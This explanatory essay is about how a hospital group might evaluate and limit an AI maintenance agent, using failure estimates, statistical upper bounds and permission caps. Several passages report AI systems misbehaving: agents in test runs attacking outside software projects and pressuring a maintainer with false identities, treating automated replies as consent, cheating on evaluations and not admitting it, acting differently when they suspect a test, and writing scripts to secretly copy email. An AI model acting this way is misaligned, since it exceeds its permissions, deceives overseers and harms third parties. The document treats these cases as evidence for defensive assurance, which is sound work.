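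Bryan and colleagues list 27 failure modes and say that the list is not exhaustive. Ten of them, such as one agent impersonating another, are new with agents. The other 17, such as misread instructions and incorrect permissions, also occur in simpler AI systems but matter more in agents.

Fourteen months later, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories. The red team had spent 12 of those months attacking agents in actual use, which confirmed some of its predictions, disproved others and revealed failures it had not anticipated. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had also moved from research into products, and the first edition had no separate category for attacks on them.

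Seven additions to a list of 27 is a lot for a team with Microsoft's access and experience, and a hospital group should expect its own first list to have gaps at least as large. Some of the additions were newer than others, however. The first edition had already included redirecting an agent's goal under "agent compromise", but it had no real precedent for attacks through the screen. Microsoft missed seven kinds of failure or only two or three, depending on how finely one sorts them.

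The failure that the red team exploited most consistently was bypassing the requirement for human approval, sometimes through a series of small steps, none of which clearly needed a review. The 2025 edition of the taxonomy already listed this failure, but that had not prevented it. Microsoft recommends using the taxonomy to ask whether and how each failure could occur in one's own system, and warns against treating it as a compliance checklist.

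### Using AI agents to find rare failures

Searches can also be automated. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used language models to invent difficult tests for a simulated robot. The robot has to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. One model writes a layout for the room, a second model criticises it, and the first revises it. A simulator then tests the robot in the revised layout. If the robot does badly, the models produce similar layouts, and if it does well, they try something different from their recent attempts.

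The researchers compared this method with two random generators. Each of the three produced 512 layouts, and the robot attempted every layout 50 times, for a total of 25,600 attempts per method. The robot failed more often and had more collisions in the layouts from the language models. The descriptions the models wrote also helped explain the failures. For example, several of the worst layouts had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, which gives the engineers a specific problem to fix.

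Some of that advantage may come from the models designing harder rooms. They generally used the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, and their regular patterns, such as walls and arcs, were less familiar to the robot, which had learned to navigate in random layouts. The random generators covered more of the space of possible rooms and found a few extreme cases by luck, so Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods. They have no absolute measure of coverage, so they can't say what share of all failures they found.

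The hospital group could do something similar in a test copy of its network, using one model to invent awkward requests and set up half-full disks for the agent. Any failure this finds belongs on the list. But a deliberate search does not show how often failures occur in ordinary work, and the group needs that rate to estimate what it missed.

### Estimating the kinds of failure nobody has seen

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) requires developers to demonstrate that the set of hazardous situations they identified is complete and correct. None of the four search methods can demonstrate this for an agent. But statisticians have long worked on the related problem of estimating how many species are missing from a sample of animals.

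Suppose the group runs the agent through 30,000 tasks in the test copy, drawn at random from last year's maintenance records. That is 15 days' work at the planned 2,000 tasks a day. The agent fails 150 times, and none of the failures is severe. The staff sort the failures into 40 kinds, of which 12 occurred once, 8 twice and 20 more often.

We can estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind by treating each of the 150 failures in the trial as if it had come after the other 149. Twelve of them would have been new, because their kinds occurred only once in the trial. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is therefore about 12 in 150, or 8%, after 149 failures, and almost the same after 150.

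This is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the size of the sample. If the group divides by tasks instead of failures, it gets 12 in 30,000 as the chance that a task produces a new kind of failure. At 2,000 tasks a day, that makes 0.8 new kinds a day at first, and the rate falls as the staff learn more of them. Using the share of failures gives the same rate, since the agent fails about ten times a day and 8% of ten is 0.8. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 12 kinds, and the true share could easily be 4% or 12%.

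A second calculation, the Chao1 lower bound, concerns how many kinds remain unseen. The ecologist and statistician Anne Chao published it in 1984. Assume for the moment that all the rare kinds are equally rare, and call the average number of times each would turn up in such a trial *r*. For rare, independent events, probability theory gives two simple relations:

- The number of kinds seen once is *r* times the number not seen at all.
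- The number of kinds seen twice is half of *r* times the number seen once.

In the trial, eight kinds occurred twice and 12 occurred once, so by the second relation, half of *r* is 8/12, and *r* is 4/3. By the first relation, the number of unseen kinds is 12 divided by 4/3, which is 9. In general, the number of unseen kinds is the square of the number seen once, divided by double the number seen twice, which here is 144/16.

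The formula's result of 9 is a minimum because some kinds of failure are rarer than others, and this variation can only push the true number above it. Suppose there were another 1,000 kinds, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in the trial. They would probably not change the counts of 12 kinds seen once and 8 seen twice, so the formula would still give 9 despite the 1,000 additional kinds. The minimum is itself an estimate, because the counts depend partly on luck. If two of the kinds seen twice had occurred only once, the counts would be 14 and 6, and the result would be 16.

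### When the estimates hold

Both estimates assume that the trial is a fair sample of the agent's future work. Drawing tasks at random from last year's records is a good start, but those records contain no requests from attackers and none from a clinic that the group will take over next spring. Failures found by red-team attacks or AI-generated tests should not be counted, because those tests are designed to cause failures. The agent also has to stay the same throughout the trial. If engineers correct its instructions after 20,000 tasks, the results from the first two-thirds of the trial come from a different version of the agent.

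The failures must also be independent of one another. One damaged update might cause 30 identical failures in a night, and counting all 30 would make the sample look larger than it is and lower the estimated share of new kinds. The staff should count such a burst as one failure.

Sorting the failures into kinds causes more trouble than either of these, because the results depend so heavily on it. If the staff treat the same mistake at different hospitals as different kinds, they might end up with 45 kinds seen once among the agent's 150 failures, and the share of new kinds would be 30%. If they sort the same 150 failures under a few broad headings and only three kinds occur once, the share would be 2%.

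*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows a similar effect in data from wearable motion sensors. The paper estimates how much of a system's future use would fall into situations with too few examples in its data. Sorting the recordings only by activity, such as walking, gave 14 situations. Adding the tilt of the sensor made 44, and adding the intensity of movement made 78, so each situation had fewer examples and a larger share of use appeared poorly covered. The paper also sorts 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis and finds that about 95% fell into categories with fewer than five examples. With so few admissions and such detailed categories, almost any hospital would have produced a high figure.

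The group should therefore settle its sorting rule before the trial. A practical rule is to count two failures as the same kind if the same safeguard would stop both. Two people can then sort the failures separately and compare their counts. The group can also check the estimate by calculating it from the first 20,000 tasks and seeing how many new kinds of failure appear in the next 1,000. A good match would support the sorting and the arithmetic but would not show that the trial resembles real use.

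It also would not show that the agent behaves the same way in real use as in the trial. If the agent can tell that it is in a test copy and acts more carefully there, the counts will leave out some of its failures, and both estimates will be too low.

### Why the estimates don't measure severity

Within these limits, the numbers are useful. Waymo already considers how often its engineers are still discovering new dangerous situations, and the Good-Turing estimate gives a similar rate. The hospital group can plan staff time to examine nearly one new kind of failure a day at first. If three a day appear once the agent is at work, the trial was probably a poor guide to the failures that occur in actual use.

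But both formulas use only the number of times each kind of failure occurred, so a misprinted label seen once counts as much as a deleted archive seen once. The nine or more unseen kinds could all be as trivial as the 40 in the trial, or one of them could disable several hospitals. Designers and testers tend to remove failures that are both common and severe, so any severe ones that remain are likely to be rare, although rare failures are not necessarily worse than common ones.

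Pal and colleagues offer a version of their measure that weights each situation by the harm it could do. This helps with situations that people can describe but have seldom observed, but nobody can assign a weight to a kind of failure that nobody has imagined.

The group can't solve this problem by applying the Good-Turing estimate to severe failures alone. The trial had no severe failures, so the estimated rate of new ones would be zero. That estimate is not credible, because an agent that caused a severe failure once in every 100,000 tasks, or about every 50 days, would still have a 74% chance of completing the trial's 30,000 tasks without one.

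## What testing can and cannot show

The hospital group could estimate how many kinds of failure its trial had missed, but it saw no severe failures in 30,000 tasks. It could still easily use that record to calculate an upper limit on how often severe failures are likely to occur.

### How much a clean trial rules out

Suppose an agent causes a severe failure in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, at random. Each task then has a 0.9999 chance of passing without one, so the chance of 30,000 such tasks in a row is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. The chance is even lower for an agent with a higher failure rate. If the group sees no severe failures in 30,000 tasks, it can therefore reject rates above 1 in 10,000 with about 95% confidence.

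The same reasoning works for any number of tasks. If the failure rate is *p* per task, the chance of *n* clean tasks is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is almost exactly e<sup>−*pn*</sup> when *p* is small. This equals 5% when *pn* is 3, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% is how often the trial would catch an agent whose failure rate was at that limit. It is not the probability that this agent is safe, which also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the trial.

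At 730,000 tasks a year, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 73 severe failures a year. The true number may be far lower, but the trial alone cannot exclude 73. Under the group's criterion, the agent may disable several hospitals simultaneously no more than once in 73 million tasks. To confirm that in the same way, the group would need 219 million clean tasks, or 300 years of the agent's normal work. If one such failure occurred during those tasks, the group would need about 346 million in total.

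A thousand test copies of the network, running in parallel, could at least get through 219 million tasks in under four months. But last year's records contain only 730,000 tasks, so the group would have to repeat each one 300 times. Repetition shows how much the agent's response to one request varies, but not how it will handle requests nobody has made yet. The copies would also need to reproduce every connection between the hospitals. If they left out the login server in the first hospital's basement, the simulated agent could never disable the second hospital by restarting that server.

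### Earlier results on software and cars

Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods could not feasibly establish the reliability of such software. By the rule of three, showing that software meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also examined models that project a program's future reliability from how its failures become rarer as engineers fix them, and found that these models still required excessive testing. The hospital group might be tempted to make a similar projection if its agent made fewer mistakes each week.

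*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that the reliability required of the most critical software is often at or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini later recalled, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the paper. The international standard IEC 61508, on the safety of electronic control systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

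The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper on driverless cars by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By then the developer would have changed the software many times, and strictly speaking the count of miles would have to restart after each substantial change.

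### What prior belief adds

Approvers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference lets them combine what they believed beforehand, the prior, with the test results. This normally requires them to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people can do honestly. In 2011, Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a less demanding approach, now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is within the limit", and the calculation assigns the remaining 10% to whichever failure rate makes the final answer worst.

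In the group's trial, the worst case is a failure rate of about 1 in 30,000, because a much lower rate would do less harm and the trial would probably have exposed a much higher one. An agent with that rate has a 37% chance of a clean trial, while an agent within the limit is almost certain to have one. The clean result therefore reduces the probability that the agent exceeds the limit from 10% to about 4%. Multiplying 4% by 1 in 30,000 gives an average of about 1.3 multi-hospital losses per million tasks, or one a year.

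One loss a year is an average, so it is not directly comparable with the upper limit of 73 from the trial alone, but it is clearly a stronger result. It is still about 100 times the group's limit. If the group had started with 99% confidence, the answer would have been about one loss in ten years. That is as much improvement as a trial ten times longer would give, but writing "99%" on a form requires no further testing.

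The prior therefore needs separate evidence, which could come from an inspection of the login restrictions or the record of a similar agent with the same permissions at other hospitals. If the supplier's confidence came from the same 30,000 tasks, using it to support the prior would count those tasks twice. For an agent whose failures nobody can fully list, even a prior of 90% may be hard to justify. The method's main advantage is that a reviewer can see how much of the conclusion comes from the prior and ask for the reasons behind it.

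### Forecasting rare behaviour

Testers can also learn more from each request by estimating how likely it is to produce the unwanted behaviour. Most tests send a request once and record whether the behaviour occurred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the probability for each request, either by collecting many answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. Much of the danger in deployment comes from the few requests most likely to produce the behaviour.

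Those highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. Suppose that, among 100 requests to the hospital's agent, the worst has a 1 in 10<sup>6</sup> chance of making it delete a folder that someone needs. Among 1,000 requests, the worst has a 1 in 10<sup>4</sup> chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to shrink by about the same fraction with every tenfold increase, so it would be about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. Among 100,000 requests, the worst would then cause a deletion about once in every 60 attempts. A tester who tried 1,000 requests once each would almost certainly have seen no deletions.

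The researchers fitted this trend to the ten highest probabilities in a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests, then extended it to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Many of the requests sought instructions for making dangerous chemicals or biological agents. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. An approver should prefer forecasts that are too high to ones that are too low, and these were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

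The hospital group would need to extrapolate from 30,000 tasks to 73 million, a factor of about 2,400. Jones and colleagues tested factors of up to 1,000, so the extrapolation is not unreasonable. The method's assumptions are a bigger obstacle. The test requests must come from the same population as the real ones, so the method does not cover users who adapt their requests to the model. Testers must also define a behaviour before they can measure its probability, so the method cannot forecast an unlisted failure. The experiments tested single answers, including answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, while an agent's job involves many steps.

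Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used a different method that approaches a rare event in stages. A tester might keep the worst tenth of the responses, try variations on the prompts that produced them, and again keep the worst tenth. After three rounds, the remaining responses represent about 1 in 1,000 of the original population. The researchers could estimate the probability of extremely long responses with as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the estimates varied substantially depending on which distribution they chose, so they warn against reading the estimates as rates for actual use.

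### What tests of agents have found

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two simulated networks that it uses to measure hacking skill. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

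Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures do not establish general failure rates. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI also had not told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, as OpenAI points out in its account. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

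The runs were meant to measure skill, and AISI had not anticipated behaviour this severe. Its security staff discovered the incident because they noticed unusual data leaving the system. A test can reveal an unlisted failure, but only if someone monitors more than the score. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents used. The rule of three assumes independent trials, so the hospital group should erase everything the agent has written in the test copy before it starts the next task.

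AISI then built a test for this behaviour, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). A model wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent faced a hard security challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other models simulated everything the agent interacted with, and the filters were again off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on an outside software project in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

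These rates come from situations designed to provoke the behaviour, and OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked much of it. An approver may learn more from the effect of adding one sentence, which told the agent that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing, this sentence reduced the number of attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. The instruction helped, but it cannot replace a safeguard because some attacks still occurred.

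In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked its operator for permission at least once in 82% of runs. The only reply it received was an automated message to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. At the hospitals, the maintenance request system might send an automatic acknowledgement at 3 a.m., which the agent could mistake for a technician's consent.

OpenAI's own simulations ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 simulated tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Both rankings can be correct because the tasks were different. Even within OpenAI's tasks, Astra had fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for login credentials. When OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added that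 an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### When an agent cheats

A test result also depends on what the testers count as a success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

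METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably admit this when asked. Suppose the hospital's agent cannot install an update, so it edits the log to show that the update succeeded. A program that checks only the log would count the task as clean, and the group would calculate 3/*n* with an *n* that is too large. The staff need to check the machine itself, at least for a random sample of tasks.

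### When an agent recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where models believe nobody is watching. Suppose the hospital's agent recognises the test copy in nine in ten tasks and is more careful in those. Only 3,000 of the 30,000 tasks then show how it would behave in real work, and the upper limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises the test copy every time, the trial sets no upper limit.

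There is some evidence that this happens. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a later investigation of the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed several models in simulations of the same situation. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did much better than its predecessors. The researchers think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing it.

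Recognising a simulation can also make behaviour worse. Astra sometimes justified its attacks in the September test by saying that the targets were not real, and Souly and colleagues believe this may have contributed to its high rate. But the stated reason may have been an excuse. At one point Astra called a piece of data fake because it had miscounted the characters as 63 instead of the required 64. It also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. An approver who sees signs of awareness therefore cannot simply adjust the failure rate up or down.

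Testers can make a simulation more realistic and search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about tests. AISI did both, but its search tools still missed some of Astra's remarks. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because OpenAI had caught and reported the behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, and a conventional test before deployment could not show whether it had.

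### Other tools, longer jobs and hostile users

Even an agent that never suspects a test may behave differently in real use, because its tools, tasks and users differ. A more capable model can also change test results, as it did in AISI's Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts.

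If the hospital group had relied on Sol's failure as evidence that its agent could not obtain administrator rights, changing the model would have made that evidence worthless. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI also said the same model might do better with other tools or a larger budget. But the result overstates the danger in some respects, because nobody was defending the network and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

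Longer jobs give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake, the risk is about 0.1% for a ten-step job and nearly 10% for a 1,000-step job. Agents on long jobs also replace the record of their earlier work with a summary, since a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The summary might omit a warning that a technician gave at the start.

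A warning in the summary may not be enough to stop an attack either. Järviniemi and colleagues stopped Mythos 5 just before its attack, changed the summary of its earlier work, and let it continue in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. With all 16, the model went ahead with the attack in every sample. When the researchers asked it directly, however, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even after they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

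Six of the seven models in that experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. This may be because the training that makes models behave well carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but the investigation could not test that explanation. For the hospital group, asking the agent what it would do at a busy hospital is therefore a poor substitute for watching it work through a whole night of maintenance.

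Hostile users change the statistics more fundamentally, because they do not choose requests at random. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a 2025 competition in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every agent failed at least once. Those models are now old, but an attacker will still repeat a request that works, so a weakness that ordinary staff would trigger once in a million tasks could cause harm every night. The 3/*n* limit from the group's trial applies only to requests like last year's, so it does not limit how often an attacker could make the agent fail.

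### What testing is still good for

Testing is still useful, because a failure can be far more informative than a success. An agent that only just met the group's criterion would have about a 1 in 2,400 chance of disabling several hospitals during 30,000 tasks. If an agent did so even once in a realistic trial, the group would have good reason to refuse it. The group might first check whether the test copy was at fault, but it should not attribute the failure to bad luck.

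Testing can also compare agents on failures that are common enough to count. Suppose the group's agent fails 150 times in 30,000 tasks and a rival fails 100 times on the same tasks. If the failures are independent, chance alone would seldom produce a difference this large, so the rival is probably better at ordinary maintenance. These results do not show whether the rival is less likely to cause a disaster. As the opposite rankings of Astra and Sol show, an agent that does better on one comparison may do worse on the other.

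Evaluators also have a mixed view of testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative beyond the settings tested. But he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat to pursue a long-term goal beyond the task at hand. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another research nonprofit, counts evaluations among the industry's best evidence about safety.

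The hospital group needs far fewer tests if it estimates separately how often the agent causes a severe failure and how often such a failure spreads to a second hospital. Its trial indicates that the agent causes a severe failure in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks, while the criterion allows a multi-hospital loss in 1 in 73 million. The agent would therefore meet the criterion if no more than 1 in 7,300 severe failures spread. By the rule of three, the group could support that figure with 21,900 attempts to make a failure spread, provided the safeguards stopped every one. At 2,000 attempts a day, this would take 11 days instead of 300 years.

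Each of the shortcut's two limits has its own 5% risk of error, and the attempts would have to resemble real severe failures, none of which the group has seen. The calculation also assumes that whatever causes the first failure leaves the safeguards intact, but an agent that finds an administrator's password could use it both to damage one hospital and to log in at the next.

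## Designing for the worst outcome when its cause is unknown

The hospital group can limit how much harm a failure of its agent does, often without knowing the cause. This matters because it cannot list every way the agent might fail, or run a trial long enough to show that the worst failures are rare. A bank that lets customers take at most £300 a day from a cash machine limits the loss whether a thief copied the card, guessed the PIN, threatened the owner or used a method nobody had thought of when the limit was set.

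Sometimes the cause of a failure stays unclear even after the failure is discovered. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that one of its agents had written scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. The company suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads), but it is not certain. A mail server configured not to forward messages outside the organisation would block the copying whatever the cause.

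### The accidents that nuclear regulators assumed

In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor builders to describe the "maximum credible accident", the worst one that experts considered believable, and to show that the public would be safe from it. Under the Commission's siting rules of 1962, builders had to assume that much of the core had melted, but they didn't have to explain why. The Commission's guidance told them to assume that all of the radioactive noble gases, half of the iodine and 1% of the solid fission products escaped from the fuel into the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. The builders then calculated how much would leak out and what dose a person at the edge of the site would receive in two hours.

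Experts disagreed about which accidents were credible, and regulators came to rely on a "design basis" of specified accidents, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe or in a steam line. Builders had to show, using pessimistic assumptions, that the plant would withstand each one. Anything more severe was a "beyond-design-basis accident", which regulators thought too unlikely to require a full defence. Specifying the accidents made the calculations more exact, but it also brought back a list of causes.

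In 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The design basis, the list of accidents the plant was designed to withstand, did not include that combination. The containment building still kept in almost all of the radioactive iodine and caesium, because a sealed building works in much the same way whatever has melted the fuel.

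However, an accident could destroy the containment meant to limit it. In the mid-1960s, experts advising the Commission realised that the molten core of a larger reactor might break through the containment building.

The weak point at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan was the choice of design basis. The operator, TEPCO, designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on a wave that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960, and raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. In 2008 a calculation for the company gave a possible height of 15.7 metres, but TEPCO asked for more study and built no higher defences. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the site and disabled most of the emergency generators and switchboards, and three reactors melted down.

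A nuclear plant can meet its design basis exactly and still have little protection against anything larger. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare for losing their installed equipment. They did this largely by buying portable pumps and generators, which staff can use to cool the fuel whether a flood, an earthquake or something else has cut the power.

### Listing what the agent is allowed to do

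For an agent, the equivalent of TEPCO's wave height is a guess about how a failure will start, such as how clever an attacker will be or how badly the model will misread a request. The hospital group can avoid that guess by assuming the agent will do the most harmful thing its permissions allow. The group can list every permission, though not every failure, because somebody had to grant each permission and a system administrator can print them out.

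Some permissions are broader than they look. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes an exercise in which Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. The model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police site. The tip ended up as spam and never reached the police. Nobody would have predicted that exact tip, but anyone who had listed "may fill in web forms" as a permission and asked which form would be the worst to misuse could have predicted something like it.

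The same question would have helped with the note about bed 4. The group would have listed "may leave notes", supposed that the agent writes the most damaging note possible, and then had to find out who or what reads it. The group could still have missed the admissions program if nobody at head office knew about it, because even a complete list of permissions may not show everything that follows from using them.

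*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares several agent incidents and argues that reviewers must test what an agent can reach by using its tools together, because each tool may look acceptable alone. Suppose the hospitals' computers keep the previous version of a program in a temporary folder so staff can return to it if an update goes wrong. An agent that is allowed to delete temporary files and install updates could remove the old version and then install a broken new one.

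### Reach, speed and time to notice

The size of the worst outcome depends on how many machines the agent can reach, how fast it affects them, and how long people take to notice the harm and stop it. The number of machines affected is the agent's speed multiplied by that time, up to the number it can reach.

Suppose the hospital agent can update 60 computers a minute. Because the monitoring screen lags, a technician may take 20 minutes to cut the agent off. In that time it can damage 60 × 20 = 1,200 computers, almost a quarter of the group's 5,000, spread over all ten hospitals. If nobody intervened, it would reach its operating limit of 2,000 tasks a day after 33 minutes. If that limit is written down but not enforced, it would update all 5,000 computers in 83 minutes.

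Faster monitoring would help only up to a point. If a computer takes five minutes to restart after an update, the agent can update 300 others before the first failure is visible. The group therefore slows the agent down by capping updates and restarts at 25 computers an hour and letting it work at only one hospital at a time. In the same 20 minutes, the agent can now damage at most 25 computers in one hospital.

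The cap has to apply to any 60 consecutive minutes. If the count reset on the hour, the agent could damage 25 computers at 2:59 and another 25 at 3:00. Even with the cap, the total damage depends on how quickly someone notices. If the monitoring screen freezes and nobody checks it during an eight-hour night, the agent can damage 200 computers, 40% of those in an average hospital in the group.

Some harm also takes much longer than 20 minutes to show. If an update contains a fault that appears after three days, the agent will have updated a whole hospital before staff see a problem. The group can require a week's pause after the first 25 computers, which would expose that fault but not one that appears after ten days.

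The harm also depends on which computers are affected. One of the 25 could be the login server that the second hospital also needs, or all 25 could be in intensive care. The group should take shared servers out of the agent's reach and limit it to two computers in any ward. Clinicians can then judge whether the hospital could treat its patients safely without the 25 computers the agent could still affect.

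### Ordinary errors with privileged access

Ordinary errors can come close to the worst case when they happen in a system with wide access. This weakens the objection a supplier may raise that its agent would never do the worst thing its permissions allow. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites two such errors, neither involving an AI agent, to counter Google DeepMind's argument that an AI system would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm.

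On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration update. It crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, made an error in late July 2012 while installing new trading software. When the software began trading on 1 August, Knight's system sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before trading opened, but nobody had acted on them. One attempt to fix the problem made it worse. The time in a reach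 calculation therefore has to run until someone stops the system, because staff may not act on a warning.

These accidents show how much the damage depended on access and speed, though not how often an agent will make such an error. CrowdStrike could have sent the update to a few thousand computers first, and Knight could have set a firm limit on the value of its trades. Either measure would also have limited the loss from many other mistakes.

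### Cutting permissions until the outcome is tolerable

The group next asks which of the worst outcomes its staff could undo. It can accept more of an outcome that they can reverse in an hour than of one that is permanent. For each permission, it then looks for a narrower version that still lets the agent do the work:

| Permission | Most harmful use | Can staff undo it? | Narrower permission |
|---|---|---|---|
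| Install updates | Stop computers from starting | Yes, by repairing each one | 25 computers an hour, at one hospital |
| Restart machines | Interrupt a patient's treatment | Not the harm to the patient | Only machines on a list that clinicians have checked |
| Reset passwords | Lock out every clinician on duty | Yes, but not the delay to treatment | Only after the account's owner confirms |
| Delete temporary files | Destroy the only copy of a scan | No | Move files to a store that the agent cannot empty |

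The second row corrects a fault in the group's earlier safeguard, which did not protect a machine supporting a patient if the inventory failed to mark it as such. If a machine is missing from a list of permitted machines, a technician only has to restart it by hand. A machine listed by mistake is still at risk, but the clinicians have far fewer entries to check.

After each cut to the agent's permissions, the group repeats the calculation, because the cut can create a new problem. For instance, if the store for old files shares a disk with the imaging system, it could fill up and stop that system. The group continues until its clinicians can tolerate the worst remaining outcome. If they still cannot, and any further cut would leave the agent with no useful work, the group should refuse approval.

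### What the document contains

The result is a document of perhaps ten pages. It lists the model version, every permission, the most harmful use of each, and the calculation of how far the harm could spread before someone stopped it. It explains how staff would repair the damage and how long that would take, and records who judged the remaining outcome tolerable and why.

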